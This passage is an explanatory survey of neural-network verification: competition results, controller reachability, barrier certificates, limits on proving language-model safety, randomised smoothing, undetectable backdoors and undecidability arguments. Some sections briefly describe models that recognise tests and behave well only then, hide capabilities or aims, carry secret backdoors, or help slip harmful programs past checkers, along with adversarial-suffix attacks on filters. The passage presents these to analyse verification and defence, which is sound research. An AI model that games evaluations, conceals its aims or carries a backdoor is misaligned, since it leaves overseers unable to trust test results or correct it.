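α,β-CROWN had also won a year earlier, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, in a smaller contest with seven ranked tools and 25 benchmarks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe that contest in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. NeuralSAT fell to fourth place in 2026 partly because of the penalties for errors. It answered 89% of the questions about sentence classifiers correctly, but its 86 errors there reduced its score on that benchmark to zero.

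The winner settled 94% of the questions, but this figure is a poor measure of how safe neural networks are, because the people who propose benchmarks choose questions that suit a contest. For two sets of photographs, they removed the ones that a basic version of CROWN could already handle. For the vision transformers, which are image classifiers built from the same kind of layers as language models, they also removed the photographs on which an attack succeeded.

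Some answers that earned points were not proofs. SobolBox, which finished twelfth, samples a network's inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports a property as true if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still earned points for 115 true properties of the ACAS Xu networks, and the maximum score on another benchmark. The scoring can detect a property wrongly reported as true only if another tool finds a counterexample.

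The results on vision transformers are doubtful for the same reason. A tool called ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported proving 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but it also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues include a warning from the benchmark's designers that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers, because the designers had filtered out most of the false properties. Certificates that a separate program can check would show whether ACT's proofs are correct.

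### Large networks and small regions

The same competition includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters and sentence classifiers with about 4,000. The results below are for α,β-CROWN.

| Networks | Parameters | Input region | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | One photograph, with between 1 and 150,528 values changed | Same label | 18 | 0 | 0 |
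| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | One small photograph, every value changed by up to 1/255 | Same label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of distance, angles and speeds | Rules about advisories | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A box around the numerical encodings of one sentence's variants | Same label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Every state within fixed limits | The certificate is valid | 6 | 6 | 0 |

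VGG16 is thousands of times larger than the ACAS Xu networks, but the 18 proofs about it are of local properties, each limited to tiny changes to one photograph. If only one pixel can change, few ReLUs are unstable, so bound propagation works well however many weights there are. The proofs therefore don't show that verifiers can cope with networks of this size in general.

Even when all 150,528 values can change, a box that lets each one move by up to 1/255 in either direction contains only about one part in 10³¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ of all possible images. Nearly all possible images are meaningless noise, so volume is only a rough guide to what a proof leaves out.

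The sentence classifiers are much smaller, but the property is more demanding. Each box has 30 dimensions and is just large enough to contain the encodings of many versions of a sentence, from spelling changes to full paraphrases. The verifier found a wrongly classified point in 61% of the boxes, even though the developers had trained the networks to resist such errors. Each of these points is a list of numbers and may not correspond to any sentence.

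Network size is therefore a poor measure of what a verifier can do. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet 77 of the transformers' properties remained unsettled. This is partly because transformers contain operations, such as multiplying two computed values, that are harder to bound tightly than ReLUs, and partly because the easy photographs had been removed.

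### Networks that steer something

A network that controls a machine repeatedly reads the machine's state and issues a command, which changes the state it reads next, so a proof about one command isn't enough. Tools usually compute a *reachable set*, a region guaranteed to contain every state the machine could be in at a given time. A tool starts with the set of possible initial states, bounds the network's commands over that set, works out which states the machine could be in by the next reading, and repeats.

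Errors can grow quickly in this process. Suppose a cart starts within 1 metre of its target, and every second a network moves it by −*x*/2, where *x* is its position relative to the target. The distance halves each time, so after ten seconds the cart is within 1 millimetre of the target. But a tool that tracks the position and the command separately allows for any combination of a position between −1 and 1 and a move between −½ and ½. It therefore calculates that the next position is between −1.5 and 1.5, and after ten seconds its reachable set extends almost 58 metres in each direction.

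Better tools keep track of how position and command are related. Some use a *Taylor model*, which describes each state as a polynomial in the starting values plus a small error interval. They also enclose the motion between readings, so a violation there can't go unnoticed.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 control problems. In one problem, a car is following another at about 30 metres per second when the car in front starts to brake. The following car's controller has five layers of 20 units and issues a command every tenth of a second. All four tools proved that this car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds, and the proofs took between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds to compute. They cover starting distances of 79 to 100 metres, but only one braking command and a range of only 0.2 metres per second in each car's speed.

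Harder problems quickly reach the tools' limits:

| Machine | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor drone, 12 state variables | 5 seconds | CORA proved the property in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes after dividing the starting region into 1,024 parts |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 10 seconds | CORA proved it in under four minutes, but only with each starting range cut to 40% of its width |
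| Spacecraft approaching another to dock | 40 seconds | No tool proved it for the full starting region |

JuliaReach, another of the four, proved the drone property only for starting ranges one hundredth as wide. Six of the starting values vary, so this covers a trillionth of the volume. The spacecraft's speed limit falls as it gets closer, which creates a curved boundary. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the lack of a proof to this boundary, since the controller and the physics are fairly simple. None of the controllers has more than 1,000 units or more than five hidden layers. The set of problems the tools can solve has hardly changed since 2025.

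The way a controller is trained can greatly affect how long it takes to verify. For a robot that has to go round an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

What can be proved depends on the model of the machine as well as the network. Immrax assumes that a controller updates its command continuously, whereas the other three tools assume that it holds each command until the next reading. For a pendulum controller that reads the state 20 times a second, those three tools proved the required property, but immrax found a violation. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems.

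### Collision advice over ten seconds

One of the 12 problems puts VerticalCAS, which is related to the ACAS Xu networks, in a control loop. VerticalCAS consists of nine small networks that tell a pilot every second whether to climb or descend. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and is descending towards it. The specification requires a vertical gap of more than 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds, whatever acceleration the pilot chooses within the advisory's allowed range.

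The tools can't efficiently check every combination of accelerations the pilot might choose, so they test two simple strategies. In the first, the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. In the second, the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach obtained the same results.

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Least helpful acceleration |
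|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

At 22.5 feet per second, whether the networks satisfy the specification depends on how the pilot responds. Even at 19.5, the result covers only two pilot strategies, not every response the pilot could choose. A violation also doesn't mean a near miss, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally when the ten seconds end. Still, an autopilot designer would learn more from this table than from a proof that each separate advisory is reasonable.

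### Certificates that cover all future time

A reachable set covers a fixed period. To show that a machine stays safe for ever, researchers use the same induction as for the traffic lights. Let F(*x*) be the state that follows *x* under the controller. A *barrier function* *b* marks out a set of states, those with *b*(*x*) ≤ 0, and has to satisfy two conditions:

1. If *b*(*x*) ≤ 0, then *x* is a safe state.
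2. If *b*(*x*) ≤ 0, then *b*(F(*x*)) ≤ 0.

A machine that starts inside the set can then never leave it, so it never becomes unsafe. Both conditions concern only one step, so checking them doesn't require following the machine's path.

A *Lyapunov function* V shows that a machine settles at its target. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it has to fall at every step:

V(F(*x*)) < V(*x*) for every *x* other than the target.

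For the cart, V(*x*) = |*x*| works, because F(*x*) = *x*/2 and |*x*/2| < |*x*|. This line of algebra replaces the ten-second calculation and covers every starting position. For a more complicated machine, the inequality may hold only in some region around the target. If it holds wherever V is below some value *c*, a machine that starts in that region stays in it. If the region is also bounded and F and V are continuous, the machine approaches the target.

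Finding such functions by hand is difficult, so researchers train a neural network to act as *b* or V. If the trained network violates the conditions, a sound verifier that checks it afterwards will not certify it. If the physics can be written as a network, the controller, the physics and the certificate can be combined into a single network, and the conditions become ordinary properties of its output.

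The safety certificates in the 2026 neural network competition are barrier functions of this type, for control tasks with two to six state variables. They come closest to a global property, because the conditions must hold at every state within fixed limits. Three tools settled all 12 questions, and half of the certificates were invalid. The designers supply two certificates for each task, one straight from initial training and one that they refined, which may explain the even split.

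Another benchmark concerns a learned Lyapunov function for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The designers divided the region around the target into rings, and the tools had to determine whether the Lyapunov conditions hold in each one. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 of the 80 properties and refuted 12, while no other tool proved any. But the benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. The proofs apply to a real drone only if someone also bounds the difference between the network and the equations, and between the equations and the drone's actual motion.

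### Whether anyone relies on these proofs

Aviation has the strongest tradition of demanding such evidence. Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, contributed three networks to the competition. They use sensor readings to estimate how long a component will last, and have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. The company specified that small changes in a few readings must not alter the estimate much, that the estimate must move in the right direction when certain readings worsen, and that readings in particular ranges must give estimates in an expected range. In 2026 seven tools settled all 62 questions, proving 45 properties and refuting 17.

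Collins says that a safety-critical function based on machine learning needs high-assurance verification methods before authorities will approve it. In April 2023, it published a study with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on using formal methods to provide that assurance. Its example is a cautious place to start, because the estimates mainly help airlines schedule maintenance, and a wrong estimate is less immediately dangerous than wrong advice about a collision.

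The tools are also becoming available to ordinary engineers. The 2026 release of MathWorks' engineering software includes a tutorial, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, as one step in a project on verifying and deploying the collision-avoidance networks. The joint study and the tutorial are signs of serious interest, but they fall well short of an authority approving an aircraft function because of a proof about its network.

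## Why large language models resist such proofs

Nobody has proved that a large language model never gives a dangerous answer, or anything close to it. The models are huge, and their operations are hard to bound tightly. Each token a model writes also becomes part of its next input. Text has no equivalent of changing every pixel slightly, and the properties that matter most have no formula. Faster computers and better algorithms can help with size and loose bounds, but not with defining harm or determining which sentences mean the same thing.

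### Size and loose bounds

The proofs about VGG16 showed that size alone is not the main obstacle. Interval bounds take little computation, so a company that can run a model with a trillion parameters could also calculate sound intervals for it. But those intervals would be far too wide to prove anything. If each of 100 layers made its ranges only 10% wider than necessary, the final range would be almost 14,000 times too wide.

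Language models are *transformers*, networks built around an operation called *attention*. At each position in a text, an attention "head" gives every token it can see a score, by multiplying numbers computed from the two positions. The *softmax* function then turns the scores *s*₁, …, *s*_K into weights,

weight of token *j* = exp(*s*_j) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*_K)),

and the head outputs a weighted average of information from the K tokens. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) attributes the difficulty of verifying transformers to these products and to softmax, and describes the subject as underexplored.

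A verifier that tracks each range separately loses information in both multiplication and softmax. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, then *x* × *x* lies between 0 and 1, but a tool that treats the two factors as unrelated gets a range from −1 to 1. With softmax, the tool ignores that the weights add up to one. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights, which lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. The ranges alone would allow the first two weights to both be 0.5. But the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, which leaves at most 0.3 for the second, so the first token always gets the most weight.

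Better algorithms can recover some of the lost precision. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) found a fast way to calculate the exact worst case for a weighted sum of softmax outputs when each score has its own range. They tested it on small networks that split an image into 16 patches, one token per patch, and tell a handwritten 0 from a 1. At one level of disturbance, the share of images they could prove robust rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With 49 patches, it rose from 46.5% to 92.5%. With all ten digits and 16 patches, however, it reached only 1.2%.

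They also prove that no method can get a tighter bound from the score ranges alone, so further progress requires tracking how the scores depend on one another, which takes more computation. In a synthetic test, their method proved 18% of the properties with 4 tokens, 5% with 8, under 1% with 16 and none with 32 or more, while current language models can read hundreds of thousands of tokens at once.

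*Layer normalisation*, another standard part of a transformer, subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation could be close to zero, the bounds become very large. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the vision-transformer benchmark avoids this problem by replacing layer normalisation with a simpler operation, and it also uses fewer layers and heads. Zhang and colleagues instead use the fact that, before any rescaling, a normalised value cannot exceed √(*d* − 1), where *d* is the number of values. For GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with *d* = 768, the limit is 27.7. This keeps the bounds finite, but a bound that reaches the limit gives no information about the particular input.

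### The encoding gap

If every pixel of a photograph changes by at most 1/255, the photograph still shows the same thing. But changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and two sentences can mean the same thing without sharing a word. Researchers therefore use a neural network to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, its *encoding*, and draw boxes around these encodings. However, most points in such a box are not the encoding of any sentence, and some paraphrases fall outside it. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap and propose ways to measure it.

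Researchers studied two filters for chatbots. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other medical queries. The researchers drew three kinds of boxes around the encodings of known questions. For each kind, they measured how many boxes a verifier could prove the filter labels correctly at every point. They also measured how many new variants of the questions fell inside any of the boxes.

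| Boxes | "Are you a robot?": boxes proved | New variants inside | Medical: boxes proved | New variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny cubes (±0.005) | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Larger cubes (±0.05) | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes fitted around variants of each question | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The share proved is very high for the tiny cubes, but in the medical case they contained only 10 of 11,209 new variants. The fitted boxes are a better compromise. Using a complete verifier and training the filters to resist attacks inside such boxes raised the share proved to 45% for robot questions and 82% for medical ones. Neither step changes how many variants fall inside the boxes, because that depends on the encoder and the variants used to draw the boxes.

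Most of the new variants were also easy cases, with a typing error ("Are you a robt?") or a repeated word. Real users vary their phrasing more. When the researchers asked a language model for paraphrases, some changed the meaning. For example, the model turned a question about whether the user was chatting to a human into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" A box drawn around such sentences may force the filter to mislabel them. The researchers found few boxes that contained known sentences of the wrong kind (at most 3 in 3,400), but they could count only the sentences they had.

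The proofs also cover only the small classifier that reads the encodings, not the encoder, which has at least 22 million parameters. Before any special training, the verifier proved 59% of the medical boxes with the smallest encoder, but only 11% with a 1.3-billion-parameter encoder and 13% with a 2.7-billion-parameter one. The boxes from these two larger encoders were far larger.

The competition's safeNLP sentence classifiers come from this work and have the same gap. More computing power cannot close it, because users may still fool the filter with phrasings outside the boxes.

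### One token at a time

One simple property to prove about a classifier is that its label stays the same. There is no comparable formal definition of a harmless or honest answer. Some narrower properties can be defined formally, such as that a model which has learned a certain password never prints it. Even then, a proof has to account for the model generating text one token at a time.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model could have written any of up to 10¹⁵ different texts after just three tokens. A tiny change in the probabilities can also change which token the program picks, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different. By contrast, the reachable states of the machines in the previous section are neighbouring, so a tool can enclose them in one region.

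A proof could bound the probability at each step instead of following whole answers. If the chance that the next token completes the password is at most one in a million, whatever the text so far, then the chance that the password appears in a 1,000-token answer is at most one in a thousand. But this bound must hold for every possible preceding text, which makes it a global property of the whole transformer, and verifiers struggle to prove even local properties. A better algorithm might find a condition that holds at every step, like a barrier function for a machine, but nobody has found a useful one for the free text of a large model.

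### What has been proved about GPT-2

GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, are among the largest language models for which researchers have published bounds of this kind. Zhang and colleagues studied two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that other researchers had found to attend to an earlier copy of the same word. Using 60 sentences in which a name appears twice, they tried to prove that the token each head gives the most weight would stay the same if each number in the tokens' encodings changed by up to 0.0005. They proved this in all 60 sentences for one head, but in only one sentence for the other. With changes of up to 0.002, they could no longer prove it for either head.

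Each box contains only one sentence, because changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of the change needed to replace a token with its nearest neighbour. The proofs therefore cover that sentence and points that no text produces. They are still useful to researchers who want to know whether a head's apparent role is robust, which examining single inputs had not revealed for these two heads.

The proofs also cover less than the figure of 124 million parameters suggests. Which tokens a first-layer head attends to depends mainly on about 100,000 weights and the token encodings. For later layers and the model's final output, Zhang and colleagues estimate one error term by sampling and multiply it by a safety factor, so these results are not complete proofs. A search of 450 cases found no counterexample. On GPT-2 medium, they certified 41.1% of cases, taking about 45 minutes for each, while their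 search for counterexamples suggested that the true share might be as high as 90.9%.

### Proofs that use a network's mechanism

A proof can be much shorter if its author knows how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and one attention head. The networks read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and have to output the largest. On average, they are right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

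The researchers found that the head gives each integer about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, then copies what it attends to. For the input 3, 17, 18, 20, the number 20 gets about 90% of the weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The researchers used these observations in proofs of a lower limit on accuracy over all possible inputs.

| Proof | What it uses | Accuracy guaranteed | Arithmetic operations |
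|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing, it runs every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) |
| Medium | The network's division into three separate paths | 95.31% | 2²⁵ (34 million) |
| Short | Also that attention depends mainly on the size of the number | 70.2% | 2²¹ (2 million) |

The medium proof works because the head outputs a weighted average. This means that if the network is right on certain simpler inputs, made from at most three of the original input's numbers, it must also be right on the original input. The proof therefore checks only those simpler inputs, which takes about four million times less computation than brute force. But it guarantees only that the failure rate is at most 4.69%, almost 60 times the real one, and the failure rate is usually what matters for safety.

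Proofs for larger models would have to work like the short proof. The work in the medium proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so a model with 100,000 tokens would need about 10¹⁵ checks, even for this simple task. The short proof would need about 10¹⁰, because its work grows with the square. But it has to replace parts of the network with simpler approximations and assume that their errors combine in the worst possible way.

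Gross and colleagues identify these combined errors as the main obstacle. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 errors of up to 0.001 each. In the worst case they add up to 10, but if their signs are random the total is usually around 0.1. A proof has to use the larger figure unless its author can explain why the errors cancel, and there may be no short explanation. They suggest that future work might settle for bounds that hold in typical cases. Such a bound would no longer be a proof, and it could fail badly if training or an attacker caused the errors to add up.

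Later work has applied the method to other small networks. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, studied networks that learn to combine permutations of five objects. Their proof ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to judge explanations, because a more faithful explanation allows a tighter bound or a shorter proof. Judging explanations is probably a better use for these proofs than certifying models, since nobody can yet explain a large language model in nearly enough detail.

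### Failure rates inferred from tests

Developers can test a model of any size. If it fails with probability *p* on each independent test, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the usual upper limit at 95% confidence,

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.0003 at 95% confidence, which still allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering that limit to one in a billion would require three billion tests without a failure. Cheaper computing could make that many tests affordable, but a person or program would also have to reliably recognise any failure among three billion answers.

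The limit applies only if the tests resemble real use, and attackers deliberately use prompts that the tests are unlikely to include. Suppose one prompt in ten billion makes a model give instructions for a weapon. Ten thousand random tests will almost certainly miss it, and ordinary users will hardly ever write it by accident. But an attacker can search for such a prompt and, after finding it once, use it repeatedly.

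Tests can also greatly underestimate how often a model fails if the model can recognise them. Suppose a model fails in 1% of real uses, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in those. Only about 100 of 10,000 tests then show how it really behaves, and there is a 37% chance that none of these produces a failure. If none does, its developers would conclude that it fails in at most 0.03% of uses, when the real figure is 1%.

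*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that behaviour that undermines control is now a major challenge to safety testing, and calls for evaluations that work even when a model can tell that it is being tested. Such a model may hide what it can do or conceal that its aims differ from its developers'. Companies also increasingly use AI systems to carry out the evaluations, so people may struggle to check the testing. Sampling from real conversations would avoid the difference between tests and use, but any failures would then affect real users.

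### Exact bounds for one prompt

For a single prompt, a program can sometimes compute exact bounds on the probability that the reply obeys a rule, instead of estimating it from samples, because the model outputs the probability of every token. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a method that searches the tree of possible replies and keeps lower and upper bounds on that probability.

Suppose the model that controls two doors must never write "open B". Before the search, the probability that it obeys could be anything from 0 to 100%. The search follows "wait" and "open A" to the end and finds permitted replies with a combined probability of 10.6%, which becomes the lower limit. It also follows "open B" and finds a violation with a probability of 2.4%, which lowers the upper limit to 97.6%. It continues with the most probable beginning it has not yet explored. The limits are correct at every step, so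 the program can stop at any time.

This is a guarantee about a language model's output that doesn't depend on a 95% confidence level, but it covers only one prompt at a time. It also works best for short replies. If the most likely token always has a probability of 90%, the most likely 20-token reply has a probability of 12%, but the most likely 1,000-token reply has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. No search could examine enough complete replies of that length to prove that nearly all of them are permitted. A search might still prove that a model is unsafe if violations tend to occur near the beginning of a reply.

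### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* also relies on samples, but it protects against an attacker who chooses the input. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an image, run a classifier on each copy and choose the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common label has a probability of at least *p*_A under this noise, and every other label has at most *p*_B, the choice stays the same for every change to the image of length less than

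R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. If only *p*_A is known, *p*_B can be at most 1 − *p*_A, and the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*_A).

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels all 1,000 noisy copies "pedestrian". With 99.9% confidence, *p*_A is then at least 0.9931. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is about 2.46, R is 1.23. An attacker could change one value from 0 to 1, or all 150,528 values of a VGG16 image by about 0.003 each, without affecting the result. Using 100,000 copies would only increase R to about 1.9.

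The method works for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. It withstands attackers because the defender draws the noise, so the attacker cannot influence the distribution it comes from. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original classifier. That classifier has to recognise very noisy images, and each decision takes a thousand runs or more.

For text, a program can hide words at random instead of adding noise. Suppose it shows a filter only 10 randomly chosen words of a 100-word request, repeats this many times and takes the majority label. If an attacker changes three words, 73% of the samples contain none of them. So if the filter would label more than 77% of the original request's samples as harmful, the majority label stays the same whatever the three new words are. But a filter can rarely recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its words.

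*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) describes a guarantee that needs no randomness. It covers attackers who try to get a harmful request past a filter by adding up to, say, 20 meaningless tokens to the end. The defender runs the filter on the full text and on the 20 versions made by removing the last token, the last two, and so on, and refuses if the filter flags any of them. One of these 21 versions is the original request, so the attack fails whenever the filter would have flagged that request on its own. Checking the extra versions also causes more false alarms. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the defender has far more versions to check, such as 47 trillion for 10 tokens hidden among 100 others.

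Both methods protect a yes-or-no decision about a request, so they avoid having to verify long answers. Neither protects against an attacker who completely rewrites the request, because there is still no formula for when two requests mean the same thing.

### Backdoors that tests cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, 2022) proves a limit on what testing can find. It shows that a dishonest developer can give a classifier a *backdoor*, a secret way of altering almost any input slightly so that the classifier gives whatever answer the developer wants. Someone without the secret who can only run the classifier has no efficient way to find even one input on which it differs from a classifier without the backdoor. This holds as long as nobody can forge digital signatures, which much of internet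 security also assumes. For some simple types of network, and under other cryptographic assumptions, the paper also constructs backdoors that stay hidden even from people who can read all the weights. Andis Draguns and colleagues (2024) have since designed backdoors for language models that testers cannot trigger without the secret.

These results concern deliberate sabotage and give no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such backdoors. But they mean that no practical number of tests can rule out sabotage by a model's supplier, because the results of even a billion tests would be the same with or without the backdoor.

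A sound verifier will never report that a classifier with a backdoor is robust to small changes, because it isn't. A complete verifier would eventually find an input that triggers the backdoor, but doing so quickly would in effect require forging a signature. Randomised smoothing also helps, because Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any classifier. An alteration shorter than R cannot change the vote, even if the classifier has a backdoor nobody knows about.

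A sound verifier currently returns "unknown" for almost every question about a large language model's robustness. A sabotaged model gets the same result as one that has not been tampered with, so buyers have to rely on knowing who trained the model and how.

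## Whether such guarantees are impossible in principle

Better algorithms might one day turn many of those "unknown" results into proofs. Some researchers argue that no algorithm could ever do this for sufficiently capable AI systems. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, conclude that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, concludes that a system cannot be both fully general and certifiably safe. Both papers rely on theorems from the 1930s to the 1950s about what computers can decide and what can be proved from axioms. Nobody disputes the theorems, but their implications for the AI systems people want to build are less clear.

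### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The *halting problem* is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. If one could, someone could use it to write a program D that reads the text of any program and predicts whether that program would stop if it read its own text. D then loops for ever if the prediction is that the program stops, and otherwise stops. When D reads its own text, the prediction is wrong either way.

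A test that could always tell whether a program is safe would solve the halting problem. Given any program M, we can write a new program that first runs M in isolation and then opens a safe that must stay shut. The new program breaks the rule if and only if M halts, so the test's answer would also show whether M halts.

*Rice's theorem* (1953) extends this result to every property of what a program computes, provided some programs have the property and others don't. Suppose a program that never outputs anything lacks the property (if it has it, use the opposite property), and let *g* be a program that has it. Then the program "run M, then do what *g* does" has the property exactly when M stops.

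*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to AI, and the first part of its argument is correct. An AI system is a program, and some programs never give a harmful output while others do. So no procedure can decide for every AI system whether it is safe, even given a perfect definition of harm.

The limit affects lists of permitted behaviours differently from lists of prohibited ones. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs and decides which ones may run. Every entry on the gatekeeper's lists needs evidence a machine can check in finite time.

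| Rule | Can a prohibited list cover every program that breaks it? | Can a permitted list cover every program that obeys it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The first rule is a safety property, so a finite record can prove that a program has broken it, but not that the program never will. Some violations of the other two rules cannot be proved by any finite record, because a missing answer or report line may only be late.

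AI systems can make the search for violations much faster, but they can't remove the limit. Kang and Kim (2026) prove in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* that any testing program that always stops after finitely many tests will miss the violations in infinitely many unsafe programs, however well it chooses its tests.

### Every program and one program

The impossibility argument is invalid because a particular program can be verifiable even if no procedure works for every program. Induction was enough to verify the traffic-light controller on infinitely many runs, and Kang and Kim note that safety proofs for programs usually use induction too.

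Some safe programs have no proof of safety. If they all had one, a computer could decide whether any program is safe by searching for a proof and a violation at the same time, because it would always find one or the other. No computer can decide this for every program. Pérez-Acle shows how to write a safe program that a given permitted list must leave out. The program searches for evidence that would put it on the list, and opens the safe if it finds any. A reliable list can't include this program, because the program would then find the evidence and open the safe. The search therefore never ends, and the safe stays shut. In Pérez-Acle's examples, the program is only about 940 characters longer than the code that checks the evidence.

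Another of his programs checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not settled as of November 2026.

Designers don't need either program. To see how often ordinary programs are hard to check, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones with 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs. Running each for 32 steps missed at most 0.2% at any program length, and 128 steps missed none. These programs are far too simple to represent AI systems, but the result suggests that hard cases mostly come from deliberate design. An AI system trying to get a harmful program past a checker could design such a case, but a gatekeeper that demands a proof will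 refuse it.

### Generality does not rule out proof

Gumbau Mezquita makes a stronger claim, which he calls the Expressivity Invariant, that any system expressive enough to be generally intelligent is too expressive to certify. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues similarly argue that a system's generality makes it impossible to control.

Some questions about a fully general system are undecidable, but other properties of it can be easy to prove. For example, a short program could run any program the user supplies and, if that program stops and returns a whole number, output twice that number. It can carry out every computation that any computer can, and no procedure can always predict whether it will answer. Yet every number it outputs is even, because it is twice a whole number. Similarly, a program that can run any other program but has no instruction for opening a safe provably never opens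 one.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that rewrite themselves, and proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every such system whether its next version will keep a required property. He infers that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system that has stopped changing. But a program could answer every request with "1" today, "2" tomorrow, and so on forever. It would never stop changing, yet a single proof by induction shows that every version gives an answer. Designers could also require a new proof before each version replaces the last. The system would then have to wait for each proof and keep the old version whenever nobody found one.

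### Finite machines

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A neural network with a fixed number of inputs does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. Melo and colleagues point out that if the network's input has L bits, a computer could run the network on all 2^L inputs and check each output, so the question is decidable. But a language model has far too many possible prompts to check this way, just as it has too many possible answers to list.

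Pérez-Acle proves that cleverer methods can't always avoid such long computations. Suppose the rule is that a program must not open the safe in its first million steps. A program can run the checker on its own text, open the safe if the checker approves it, and otherwise do nothing. If the checker finishes well before the million steps end, its verdict is wrong. So a checker that is right about every program must sometimes take about as long as running the program. A faster one must sometimes make mistakes or return "unknown", as the incomplete verifiers for neural networks do.

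Gumbau Mezquita objects that finiteness doesn't help if a guarantee has to cover all possible finite hardware. He cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no procedure can list every statement that is true in all finite structures. He accepts that a procedure can decide whether a statement is true in a given finite structure. Developers run their systems on particular machines. A single proof can also often cover infinitely many sizes of machine, just as induction covered every number of ticks of the traffic lights.

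### Building from proven parts

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems that are provable from the start, instead of training a model and then trying to verify it. Designers start with a few components proved to have the required property and a few operations proved to preserve it. Everything they build from these in a finite number of steps then has the property too. For example, suppose every output must lie between 0 and 1. Averaging or multiplying two such outputs keeps the result in that range, but adding them can give a result above 1. Any formula that combines such outputs using only averages and products therefore stays in the range, however long it is.

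This works only for properties that still hold when permitted behaviours are combined. Secrecy is not one of them, because the office assistant that could read private files and send messages could also send out what it had read.

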